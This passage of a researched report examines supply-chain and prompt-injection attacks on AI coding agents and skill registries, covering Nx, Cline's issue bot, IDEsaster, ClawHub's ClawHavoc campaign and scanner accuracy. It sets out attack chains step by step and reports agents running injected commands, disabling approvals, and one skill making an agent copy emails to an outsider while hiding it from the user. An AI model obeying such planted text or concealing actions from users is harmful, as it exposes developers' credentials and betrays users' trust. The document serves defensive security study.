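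In Forever's tests, Codex ran the program chosen by the file in more than 90% of attempts, most of them with a harmless stand-in for the malware. Given a similar file written for it, Claude Code changed its settings to connect to the researchers' server in about half of the tests, which exposed a login token that an attacker could use to take over the account. These percentages don't show which agent is safer, because the two files were different and the attacks had different goals.

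Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows an instruction file is working as intended. Anoni.net had found no public response from either company by 2 November. Vendors can still change intended behaviour, as AWS did when it made Amazon Q ask before starting a project's servers. Others could make an agent ask before it changes its own settings, or stop treating Downloads as a normal project folder.

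Forever's figures also make it hard to tell how many people are at risk. The company says in one place that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and in another that half of the companies it measured had employees using these agents at all. Both figures count companies, and a company might be counted because of a single employee.

A planted instruction file can do harm without installing anything. NVIDIA demonstrated one that directed Codex to add a five-minute delay to programs written in Go. The delay would then be part of the developer's own product, and a malware scan of the computer would find nothing.

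### IDEsaster

The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that the security researcher Ari Marzouk had found over 30 vulnerabilities in AI-assisted code editors and extensions within six months. Marzouk named the collection IDEsaster, after IDE, a common term for a code editor with built-in development tools. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot and Cline. By then, 24 of the flaws had identifiers in CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities.

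The attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate editor features to steal data or run code. For example, an agent that can edit files may also be able to change the editor's settings. If those settings control which programs start, hostile text that causes the agent to change them can cause the computer to run hostile code.

AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes a flaw in Kiro that let injected instructions use its editor or MCP settings to run code without confirmation from the developer. AWS thanks Marzouk and two research groups for several findings, including this one. It also acknowledges that Amazon Q could run certain search and network commands without asking for confirmation. The search commands were a risk only if the user had an open chat session and deliberately accessed a malicious file.

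AWS responded in July and August 2025 by requiring confirmation for these actions. AWS describes Kiro's new confirmation only for Supervised mode, so developers who used the more independent Autopilot mode may not have got the same protection.

Marzouk told The Hacker News that several of the attack methods worked in every AI-assisted editor tested, which suggests a shared design problem more than separate mistakes by each vendor. But these were a researcher's demonstrations, and the number of vulnerabilities doesn't show how often attackers have used them against developers.

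### The Nx packages, August 2025

Nine months before the attack on Nx Console, an attacker compromised the main Nx packages on npm and tried to use AI assistants already on victims' computers. Strumpflohner gives Nx's account in *S1ngularity*. The attacker opened a pull request to Nx's code with commands in the title. A flaw in an automated GitHub job let these commands run, which eventually gave the attacker Nx's npm publishing token.

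On 26 August 2025, the attacker used the token to release malicious versions of several Nx packages, which had about 6 million weekly installs at the time. The malicious versions were available for four hours according to Nx, or just over five according to Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025). A timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* shows that the Nx Console extension also installed some of them automatically. A developer could receive the malware through a legitimate editor extension working as designed. Nx removed the automatic installation feature the next day.

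The malware's ordinary code collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found any, it started them with approval prompts switched off and prompted them to search for sensitive files. The assistants received this request as if the user had typed it, so they had no separate, trusted request to compare it with.

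Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* measured how well this worked, using leaked data from more than a thousand cases. About half of the victims had at least one of the three assistants installed, but many of the assistants were not properly set up. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but nearly a quarter of its attempts failed because by default it could only read files in the current project. In many other cases, the assistants searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

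The assistants helped the attacker steal data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files taken this way, while the attack as a whole exposed more than 2,000. Wiz had not seen any cryptocurrency stolen, although the attacker's first request mainly targeted wallet files.

Attackers did far more damage with the tokens taken by the ordinary code, which they used to make over 6,700 private repositories public, from at least 480 accounts. Wiz found thousands of valid credentials in those repositories. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub removed the first repositories that exposed them.

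Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools to steal data. The code in Amazon Q's extension had targeted such a tool a month earlier, but that code was meant to destroy data and never ran. Nx responded by requiring manual approval for package releases but, as it later turned out, did not extend this protection to Nx Console.

### Cline's support bot

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs as an editor extension or a command-line program. In December 2025, its maintainers set up a bot that used Claude to read and answer new issues (bug reports and requests) on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the bot could run commands.

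Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) explains how an outsider could have gone from opening an issue to publishing a new version of Cline:

1. The outsider opens an issue whose title contains an instruction. The title goes straight into the bot's context.
2. The bot follows the instruction and installs a package that the outsider controls.
3. The package's code plants malicious files in a cache that Cline's other automated jobs also use.
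4. The job that builds Cline's nightly test version loads those files, and the outsider's code steals the job's publishing tokens.

Cline had restricted what the bot could do in the repository, but the shared cache offered a way around those limits. Using separate tokens for test versions gave little protection, because Microsoft's Marketplace and Open VSX issue tokens to a publisher, so a token for Cline's test version could also publish the normal one. Khan tested the first two steps in a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the command every time.

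Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach the company, and published the findings on 9 February. According to Cline's postmortem, the company removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes. It then tried to cancel its publishing tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have working credentials. Khan passed the warning on, and Cline replied that it had replaced all the credentials.

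On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of the Cline command-line program. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), describes an added script that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The rest of the package was unchanged. Cline replaced the release about eight hours later, after roughly 4,000 downloads, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The number of affected machines was probably lower than the headline's figure, which counts each download as a separate machine.

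Cline called the added software benign, and the AI Incident Database's *Unknown Actor Reportedly Exploited Cline's Claude-Powered GitHub Issue-Triage Workflow* (2026) notes that the company found no evidence of exposed user data. But people who downloaded the release received an agent they hadn't asked for, with wide access to their computers. Cline also compared every release of its editor extension on the two extension registries with its own records and found no unauthorised versions.

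It is less certain that the attacker got the token through the bot, though that is the most likely route. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) and the blog post quoted by LWN both state that the attacker exploited the flaw Khan had described. Khan only presumes that the person who published version 2.3.0 had exploited that flaw. Several nightly builds had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggested someone had tampered with the cache, but Khan could not tell whether that person had got in through the bot.

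### What agents add to the risk

The cases differ in what the attacker supplied and how far the attack got:

| Case | Hostile code, text or both | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q 1.84.0, 2025 | Both | Attempted, but the code failed |
| Amazon Q project settings, 2026 | Code, started by a settings file | Demonstrated |
| Instruction file for Codex, 2026 | Both | Attempted on a customer's computer, then demonstrated in tests |
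| NVIDIA's instruction file | Text | Demonstrated |
| IDEsaster, 2025 | Text, or text that leads to code | Demonstrated |
| Nx packages, 2025 | Both | Harmful, mostly through the code |
| Cline 2.3.0, 2026 | Both, if the attacker used the bot | Unwanted software installed, with no known data theft |

A malicious extension already has the user's access, so it doesn't need to hijack an agent to do harm. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* describes an npm package that offered a web interface for Codex and stole its users' login tokens for a month. The package used ordinary code to read the tokens from a file, without any hostile text.

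The Nx case also suggests that agents can be unreliable tools for attackers. Wiz notes that AI makes malware more flexible and may help it avoid detection, but also adds more ways for it to fail. Attackers still seem to find the approach worthwhile. An npm attack analysed by Endor Labs stole credentials and included a stage that poisoned the victim's AI coding tools.

Khan and Snyk both point out that the separate parts of the Cline attack weren't new. The Nx attacker had already got in through text in a title, without any AI. Nx could fix its flaw by rewriting its automated job so that it never treats a title as a command. But Cline's bot had to read titles to answer them, and a model has no equally reliable way to tell a description of a problem from an instruction. Khan therefore recommended removing the bot's ability to run commands and change files.

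Forever makes a stronger case that the risk is new. Operating systems prompt the user for approval before running a program from the internet, but not before an agent reads a text file. An instruction file can therefore get past checks that would have stopped a program, and still lead to a program running. Code checks can sometimes catch the attack later, as when Forever's product recognised the malicious npm package. They would be much less useful against an instruction like the one planted in Amazon Q, which an agent could have carried out with legitimate commands.

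The risk an agent adds therefore depends on what the attacker can already do. An attacker whose extension is already running on the developer's computer gains fairly little from the agent, but one who can only write text may gain a lot, because the agent can turn that text into commands. For seven weeks, anyone with a free GitHub account could have tried this on Cline's bot without publishing an extension or stealing an account.

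## Malicious skills in agent registries

Developers who install skills choose to put strangers' instructions into an agent's context, often along with code, whereas Cline's bot read strangers' text because its job required it. Published estimates of how many skills are malicious range from about one in 600 to more than one in ten, and a single campaign on one registry accounts for most of the difference.

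### The ClawHub campaign

The highest figures come from ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is the agent that the altered Cline release installed on developers' computers. It is a general assistant, but it uses the same kind of skills as Claude Code, and many of its users are programmers. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub without a security review.

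The first malicious skill appeared on the registry on 27 January, according to Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by the emergency response team of a Chinese security company. Four days later, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account. Koi (2026) then checked all 2,857 skills there and judged 341 malicious. It traced 335 of these to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

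The campaign's skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and software updaters. Their documentation listed another program as a prerequisite, which was malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Antiy CERT treats this mainly as a trick on the human reader. The attack didn't depend on hijacking an agent, though an agent that carried out the setup steps itself would have done the same damage.

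On 16 February, Koi raised its count to 824, by which time ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills. Antiy CERT's higher figure of 1,184 dates from 5 February and covers every malicious package it found in ClawHub's history, including those already removed. Twelve accounts had uploaded these packages, and two of them uploaded 1,067, or 90%.

Later papers give percentages that don't match these counts. *SkillGate* (2026) describes the 1,184 packages as roughly 20% of listed skills, which would mean ClawHub listed about 5,900. Antiy CERT found 3,498 skills on the registry after the removals, when most of the 1,184 were already gone.

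It is also unclear how many people installed the malware. OpenSourceMalware, which reported on the campaign early, counted almost 7,000 downloads for one account, whose skills had become some of the most downloaded on ClawHub. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) describes a single skill with 7,743 downloads. ClawHub removed it on 3 February, and the attacker published a renamed version the same day. Attackers can inflate download counts, as they do with editor extensions, and a download doesn't show that anyone followed the fake setup steps.

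ClawHub responded by adding automated scanning. Unit 42 (2026), the research group of Palo Alto Networks, studied the registry from February to May and still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them used the same fake setup step as ClawHavoc. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

### Confirmed malware on other registries

The most careful count of malicious skills comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community registries that index skills stored on GitHub. They searched the instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates.

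The researchers then ran each of the 4,287 candidates in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds, with fake passwords and keys as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers independently reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the whole collection. The registries later removed all 157.

The true number is probably higher. When the researchers rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates by hand, they found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. That rate would mean about 80 more attacks among all the unconfirmed candidates, raising the share to about 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the rechecked skills contained triggers that the 60-second test had not set off. These triggers don't prove malice, but what the skills would have done if triggered is unknown.

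*MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar figure by another method. Its tool flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from seven registries, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 400 (0.27% of the total) were malicious. They had reported all 400 but were still waiting for the registries to confirm them. Both results are close to the share of editor extensions that Microsoft removed from its Marketplace in early 2025, slightly under 0.2%, though the methods have little in common.

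### Why Koi's share is 75 times higher

Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 11.9%, which is about 75 times the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues found. The ClawHavoc campaign accounts for nearly all of the difference. Without its 335 skills, Koi would have found six among the remaining 2,522, or 0.24%.

One publisher also accounts for most of the lower figure, having made 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Its skills all used the same template, and each imitated a different brand. Without them, the share would fall to about 0.07%. These percentages depend heavily on how many copies a few people uploaded, so they are a poor guide to the number of attackers.

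A campaign also makes up a larger share of a small registry. The 335 ClawHavoc skills would have made up only 0.34% of the collection of 98,380. ClawHub was small and accepted direct uploads, so one account could change its percentage of malicious skills in a day.

The date of the count matters almost as much. Liu and colleagues collected their skills in January, but the mass uploads to ClawHub only began on 31 January. Koi counted immediately after those uploads and before most of the removals. According to Antiy CERT's timeline, an audit of ClawHub on 26 January would have found no malicious skills.

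The remaining difference comes from what each team counted as malicious. Liu and colleagues counted a skill only if it behaved suspiciously in a test and two reviewers agreed, while other double-digit figures include skills that nobody had confirmed as harmful.

### What Snyk's 1,467 counts

A Snyk technical report (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted by 3 February 2026. A scanner raised at least one critical alarm for 534 of them, or 13.4%. The researchers reviewed as many flagged skills by hand as time allowed and confirmed 76 as malicious, or 1.9% of the total.

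The 13.4% is closer to a rate of suspected malware, because the critical alarms were for deceptive instructions, malicious code and suspicious downloads. People often describe it as the share of skills with critical flaws, which suggests careless programming instead. Many of the alarms were probably for ClawHavoc, because that campaign relied on suspicious downloads and the alarm for those went off for 10.9% of ClawHub's skills.

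The 1,467 are skills with at least one security issue of any severity, or 36.8% of the total. The milder issues include handling a password carelessly and reading web pages that strangers can edit, which many useful skills have to do. (One sentence in the technical report could be read as leaving out the critical issues, but Snyk's blog post labels the figure "any security issue".)

The confusion comes from the headline of that post (Snyk, 2026), which gives "1467 Malicious Payloads" and prompt injection in 36% of skills. The post's tables show 76 confirmed malicious payloads and prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub's skills. Wang and colleagues repeated the headline, writing that Snyk had documented 1,467 malicious payloads, about 19 times the number Snyk had confirmed.

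The post also states that 10.9% of ClawHub's skills contain passwords or keys. The technical report gives 0.7% for passwords or keys and 10.9% for suspicious downloads, so someone seems to have copied a number into the wrong row.

### Weaknesses in honest skills

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported that 26.1% of the 31,132 skills they collected in December 2025 had at least one vulnerability. This figure doesn't measure how many skills were malicious, because they counted malicious code, careless code, and anything that could enable harm as vulnerabilities, and they acknowledged that their scanner couldn't reliably tell these apart. A skill could be counted just for not specifying an exact version of a package it used. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, because they need to do things that look dangerous.

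The paper also reports that 5.2% of skills had patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues examined skills from the same two registries and confirmed that 0.16% were malicious. The later figure is a minimum, but the thirtyfold gap suggests that most skills with these patterns were not malicious.

The registries' own scanners produced even higher figures. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) reports that these scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The researchers compared flagged skills with the GitHub projects that contained them, to see whether the suspicious behaviour fitted the project's purpose. Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs of flagged skill and project (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The 0.52% is a share of these pairs, although the paper's abstract could be read as giving a share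 of all 238,180 skills in the study. A skill that fits its project may still be harmful.

Skills written without malicious intent can also contain flaws that attackers can exploit. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for such flaws in all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. They confirmed that 315 skills (0.65%) could run text supplied by an agent as code. They tried to exploit 22 of these flaws in a sandbox and succeeded with 21.

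The main figures measure different things:

| Source | Skills examined | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on two registries, January 2026 | 157 (0.16%) | Malicious, confirmed by tests and two reviewers |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 on seven registries, early 2026 | 400 (0.27%) | Malicious, confirmed by hand |
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub, about 1 February 2026 | 341 (11.9%) | Malicious, nearly all from one campaign |
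| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 on ClawHub, to 3 February 2026 | 76 (1.9%) | Malicious, confirmed by hand |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same 3,984 | 534 (13.4%) | At least one critical alarm |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 on two registries, December 2025 | 8,126 (26.1%) | Any vulnerability, whether deliberate or not |

### What a reviewer can't see

Anthropic's advice to read every file in an untrusted skill works less well when the skill depends on other skills. If skill A tells the agent to use skill B, and skill B installs a package, someone who reads only skill A won't see the package mentioned.

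In a July 2026 study, Jia and colleagues found that 60–78% of the security-relevant skills that others depended on were reachable only through another dependency. The same was true of 93% of potentially vulnerable MCP servers and 98% of dependencies on axios, a JavaScript package. Someone who read only the skill they were installing would have missed all of these.

Malicious skills are hard to trace because many skills share names and few declare a version or licence, so a warning about one may not identify which copies are affected. Jia and colleagues found copies of clawhub1, one of the malicious skills from ClawHub, in an unrelated GitHub repository. ClawHub could remove its own listing but not those copies.

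Li and colleagues could identify exact package versions for only a small part of ClawHub. Of those skills, 49.6% used a version with a known vulnerability, but text from an agent could reach the vulnerable code in only 3% of the affected skills. A long list of inherited packages is therefore weak evidence of risk unless someone checks how the skill uses them.

Holzbauer and colleagues found a different problem with skills that registries index but don't store. An outsider could have taken over seven abandoned GitHub repositories and changed the 121 skills that registries still linked to there. One of those skills had more than 1,000 installs. The researchers demonstrated the risk but did not report that anyone had exploited it.

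### How often agents obey a malicious skill

The harm from a malicious skill depends partly on whether the agent follows it. Yang, Fu and colleagues tested this in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (August 2026). They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company, and chose Gemini CLI and Qwen Code because both were available to its staff.

The researchers used six language models to turn 471 real commands into 2,826 harmless-looking skills, each containing a harmful command. They counted an attack as successful if the agent tried to execute the command. Across 5,629 completed runs, Gemini CLI tried to execute it about 96% of the time and Qwen Code 72–74% of the time.

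The agents explicitly recognised a safety problem in only 1.99% of runs. In most of the other failed attacks, they overlooked the harmful command or mentioned it without running it, so a failed attack seldom meant that the agent had understood the danger.

Three language models judged the results by majority vote. The verdicts closely matched those of human reviewers on a sample, but for Qwen Code the models agreed with each other no more often than chance would predict, so its figure is less certain than Gemini CLI's. The study measured attempts, and the damage from a real attempt would depend on the agent's permissions.

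These rates may not apply to other agents, since even the two in the study differed by more than 20 percentage points.

Li and colleagues tested attacks in which the skill was benign and the malicious text came instead from outside content, such as a web page or email. They had a live agent run 200 skills that their scanner had flagged. The agent executed the attacker's harmless test code in 48.5% of cases, nearly always from its own command line before the skill had started. The attack reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5% of cases, so repairing the skills would have prevented few of the attacks.

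### MCP servers and agent plugins

Much less is known about the other agent add-ons. *Agent Skills in the Wild* cites early research that found 7.2% of MCP servers vulnerable and 5.5% affected by tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hostile instructions. The 7.2% measures flaws, so it should be compared with the 26.1% for skills, not the 0.16%. The 5.5% is closer to a measure of malice, but it is not a count of confirmed malicious servers.

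None of these studies measures what share of agent plugins, such as those in Cursor's separate marketplace, are malicious. A low number of known cases would be weak evidence that malicious plugins are rare, because researchers have so far concentrated on skills, which are public and easy to collect in bulk.

### Which patterns are new

Most malicious skills use methods that attackers had already used on extension registries. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that they came from a few large campaigns and mostly adapted familiar attacks on software packages. Koi found 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's command-line tool, much as Darcula imitated Dracula. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills fetched code or instructions from elsewhere while running, so publishers could change the skills' behavior after a review, as with the two AI assistants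 on Microsoft's Marketplace.

The larger change is that most of the harmful material is outside the program code. Of the 632 harmful or suspicious elements that Liu and colleagues identified in 157 malicious skills, 84% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in program code. Someone can therefore write a malicious skill without knowing how to program, whereas a malicious browser extension requires at least some JavaScript.

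Researchers disagree on how often this text is aimed at the agent. Snyk detected prompt injection in 91% of its confirmed malicious skills, but Liu and colleagues found that only 24 of their 157 (15%) tried to override the agent's instructions. Part of the gap comes from Snyk's definition of prompt injection, which includes any deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose. A fake setup step like ClawHavoc's therefore counts even if it was written to fool a person.

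Some of the 24 have no close equivalent among extensions. One skill made the agent copy a user's outgoing emails to an outsider and not tell the user. An extension can also steal emails, but it doesn't need to persuade the user's assistant to hide the theft.

Of the five skills Unit 42 found, two made money from the agent's decisions. One posed as a financial adviser and made the agent recommend products through links that paid the publisher, who could change the recommendations at any time. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to launch a new token, which the operator had already bought at the lowest price. A scan for stolen passwords would find nothing in either case, because the agents spent money and gave advice using access their users had granted.

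## What automated scanning catches and misses

Registries receive far more submissions than people can read, so they scan them automatically and have human reviewers check only the suspicious ones. Microsoft and the Eclipse Foundation have described how they do this, but neither has published what share of malicious extensions its scanners detect. The best figures come from researchers who tested scanners on known malicious and harmless software. Several scanners that did well in one test did much worse in another.

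### How Microsoft scans its Marketplace

Microsoft said in June 2025 that when a publisher uploads an extension, several antivirus engines, including the technology behind Microsoft Defender, scan the file without running it. If they find malware, the Marketplace blocks the upload immediately.

Microsoft scans each new extension again shortly after publication, because antivirus companies can take a while to add new malware to their databases. It also periodically rescans everything on the Marketplace. An unchanged extension can therefore pass its first scan and fail a later one, but some people may have installed it by then.

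Microsoft also runs each incoming VS Code extension in a sandbox and watches for malicious behaviour. If this test or a rescan flags an extension, security engineers review it before removing it, to avoid false positives. Even so, Microsoft wrongly removed the Material Theme extension in February 2025.

The last check is user reports, which lead Microsoft to rescan the extension and have security experts examine it. The support team usually replies within one business day. Microsoft doesn't say how many of its 136 reviews from early 2025 began with user reports, so most of them could have. The 110 removals that followed show that the process as a whole finds malware, but not how much of it the scanners find.

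The Marketplace also automatically rejects names that people could easily mistake for a popular publisher's. In June 2025, Microsoft was still working on ways to detect extensions that copy another's logo or link to its code repository.

### Open VSX's checks before publication

Until 2026, the Eclipse Foundation mostly investigated Open VSX extensions after someone reported them. The foundation's *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX* explains that this approach couldn't keep up with the number of new extensions. The foundation hired security consultants to help build a system that checks extensions before publication.

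The system compares the names of extensions and publishers to catch imitations. heise's *Bugs without bounty* gives the example of "esllint" posing as the popular tool "eslint". The system also searches for passwords and keys that publishers have included by accident, like the tokens Wiz found in 2025, and for code that matches known malware. Suspicious uploads go into quarantine, where administrators review them.

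The Eclipse Foundation planned to run the checks in February 2026 without blocking anything, to reduce false alarms, and to begin enforcing them in March. In April, heise described the checks and the quarantine as in use. The first phase covered only new uploads, and the foundation's *Short-Term Security Improvements for Open VSX* left scanning extensions already in the registry for later.

Koi Security's *Open Sesame* describes a serious early fault in the new system, which could treat scans that had failed to run as clean and publish the extension as having passed. Koi reported this on 8 February, and the Open VSX team fixed it three days later. If the foundation kept to its schedule, the checks weren't yet blocking anything, so the fault probably made little practical difference. It would have mattered much more in March, because users could not have told from the registry that an extension's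 scans had not run.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the checks work now, because they see only the failures. An account from the Open VSX side in Security Boulevard describes the checks in some detail, along with new monitoring for unusual spikes in downloads, but does not say how many malicious extensions they have caught. The 77 counterfeit extensions that Mascellino described appeared in late July, months after enforcement was due to begin. In October, Boychenko reported malicious themes in both Open VSX and Microsoft's Marketplace. These cases show that some malicious extensions still get through, but not how many the checks stop.

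### Nx Console passed both registries' checks

The malicious version of Nx Console from May 2026, the clearest test of both systems, passed Microsoft's automated checks and Open VSX's scan. According to Nx, Microsoft's checks covered its signature, its manifest and basic signs of malware.

A maintainer caught the malware instead, because Microsoft sent a routine email about a release that Nx had not planned. Microsoft's rescan or sandbox test might have caught it eventually, but neither appears in Nx's timeline.

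The maintainer could tell the upload was suspicious just by knowing the release schedule, which the scanners didn't have. Anyone outside Nx would have had to find the malicious code itself, because the upload otherwise looked normal. It came from a real contributor's account and belonged to a well-known tool, and a tool for managing large codebases has good reasons to read files and run commands.

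### Why most alarms can be false

Researchers usually report three figures for a scanner:

- **Precision** is the share of its alarms that are correct.
- **Recall** is the share of malicious items that it flags.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake.

A scanner can have high recall and a low false-positive rate but still have poor precision, because malicious submissions are rare. Suppose a registry receives 100,000 submissions, of which 160 are malicious. This is a hypothetical case, but the proportion matches the 0.16% of skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious. The registry's scanner has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, which gives these results:

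| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 152 | 998 | 1,150 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 98,842 | 98,850 |
| Total | 160 | 99,840 | 100,000 |

The scanner finds 152 of the 160 malicious submissions, but it also flags about 998 harmless ones, so about seven out of eight alarms are false (13% precision).

The same scanner would look much better in a typical laboratory test. Given 100 malicious and 100 harmless items, it would flag 95 malicious items and one harmless one, for a precision of 99%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be even more misleading. The scanner's accuracy in the hypothetical registry is 99.0%, but a scanner that never flagged anything would score 99.8%.

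If the registry blocks everything the scanner flags, it rejects nearly a thousand legitimate submissions. Having people review every flagged submission, at an hour each, would take 1,150 hours, more than half a working year for one person. The registry could make the scanner less sensitive, but then more malware would get through.

### What happened to Chrome classifiers outside the laboratory

*It’s not Easy* tested whether machine learning could detect malicious extensions in the Chrome Web Store. The researchers used 7,140 extensions that Google had removed as malware and 63,598 that they assumed were harmless because they had last changed before 2023 and were still in the store in November 2023.

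They used 80% of this collection to train three classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples. The first used only an extension's code. The second used other information about the extension, such as its permissions, file sizes, user reviews and how many extensions its publisher had released. The third used both.

On the remaining 20% of the collection, all three classifiers were about 98% accurate. The combined one had 95.4% recall and a 1.3% false-positive rate, close to the rates in the hypothetical registry. Its precision was 89%, much higher than in the registry, mainly because about one in ten extensions in the test was malicious.

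The researchers then tried the classifiers on 35,462 extensions that publishers had released or updated in 2023, without knowing which were malicious. Each classifier flagged between 2,638 and 3,793 of them, far more than the researchers considered plausible. They therefore examined only the 1,131 that all three had flagged. In laboratory tests, 98% of the extensions that all three flagged had been malicious.

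Google had already removed 28 of the 1,131 flagged extensions as malware when the researchers began their review. The researchers checked another 200 by hand, which took from a few minutes to several hours each, and confirmed that 40 were malicious. The classifiers had therefore found at least 68 malicious extensions that had passed Google's vetting, with more than 13 million users in total. But only 20% of the alarms checked by hand were clearly correct.

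That 20% is a rough figure, though still far below 98%. The researchers chose the 200 from groups of similar extensions, so the sample was not random, and they classed 12 more as suspicious.

The rarity of malicious extensions explains some of the drop, but the extensions had also changed. To measure this, the researchers retrained the classifiers without any malicious extensions from 2023. The retrained classifiers missed 4–6% of the older malicious extensions, but 54–79% of those from 2023. Rarity can't explain this result, because it affects precision, not recall.

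One cause was Google's new extension format, Manifest V3. In 2021, when the classifier had no examples in the new format to learn from, it caught 16% of the malicious extensions that used it. After the researchers added that year's examples to the training data, the classifier caught 45% of the malicious Manifest V3 extensions from 2022.

Regular retraining helped and required few new labels. In a simulation of 2022, the researchers reduced the classifier's total errors by adding 15 correctly labelled extensions to the training data each month, choosing the ones it had been least certain about. When they chose the 15 at random, the classifier often did worse than with no retraining.

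Making the classifier more cautious cut the false-positive rate from about 1% to 0.05%, but recall fell from 95.5% to 90.5%. In the hypothetical registry, that would mean about 145 true alarms and 47 false ones, raising precision from 13% to 76%. This would probably be a good trade for a registry with few reviewers, but the rates come from the laboratory, and recall would fall as extensions changed.

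### Antivirus engines and browser malware

VirusTotal had never received most of the malicious Chrome extensions in Moreno and colleagues' study, which left open whether antivirus engines would have flagged them. *It's not Easy* also helps settle that question, as it reports the results of submitting all 7,140 of its malicious extensions to VirusTotal. At least one engine flagged 293 of them (4%), and two or more flagged 173 (2.4%).

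The 4% is much lower than the 31% that Moreno and colleagues found among the 270 files VirusTotal already had. People had presumably uploaded many of those files because they looked suspicious, which would make them easier to detect. The 4% is therefore better evidence of how the engines handle browser malware in general. Google's broad use of the malware label may explain some of the misses.

Two services that rate the risk of Chrome extensions did little better. Only 11 of the study's 40 confirmed malicious extensions had the highest risk rating on ChromeStats.

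### Three tests of skill scanners

A skill scanner has to examine both code and written instructions. Three studies from 2026 each compared such scanners on a different collection of malicious and harmless skills.

The largest collection is *MalSkillBench*, with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The team recovered 703 of the malicious skills from ClawHub, and two researchers reviewed each one. Because most of these came from a few campaigns, the team added 3,214 skills written by a language model to cover a wider range of attacks. They tested each of these with a coding agent in a sandbox and kept only those that showed evidence of the intended harm. The other 27 malicious skills came from the test files of existing scanners.

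The evidence is stronger for code than for text. Malicious code leaves a record of the files it opens, the programs it starts and the servers it contacts. For hostile text, the researchers relied mainly on another language model to judge the agent's response. They also kept skills whose hostile instructions the agent had noticed and refused, so some text attacks may not work in practice. Two researchers checked a sample of 300 generated skills and agreed with every label.

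Wang and colleagues tested their own scanner, MalSkills, on a much smaller collection with a similar name, MalSkillsBench. It contains 100 distinct malicious skills from publicly reported ClawHub incidents and 100 popular harmless ones. MalSkills lists the sensitive operations in a skill, such as reading a file or contacting a server, and traces how data passes between them. It then uses fixed patterns and a language model to decide whether the skill is malicious. Without the language model's judgement, the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 49%.

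*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a scanner called SCS. It translates a skill's written instructions into simple program-like steps so it can trace data through the instructions and scripts together. It then applies fixed rules. The researchers compared SCS with seven other methods on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, which they had checked by hand. They ran most of the methods with five language models and averaged the results.

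The table gives precision first and recall second. The Sentry and Cisco scanners can also run without a language model, but these results are for the versions that use one.

| Scanner | *MalSkillBench* | Wang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner | 80.5%, 98.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 84.6%, 86.6% | Not tested | 82.0%, 84.3% |
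| Skill Scanner (Cisco) | 71.4%, 92.7% | 81%, 96% | 62.8%, 89.7% |
| MalSkills | Not tested | 95%, 92% | 61.8%, 93.7% |
| SCS | Not tested | Not tested | 80.2%, 95.2% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 93.2%, 28.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| VirusTotal | 99.5%, 21.6% | Not tested | Not tested |

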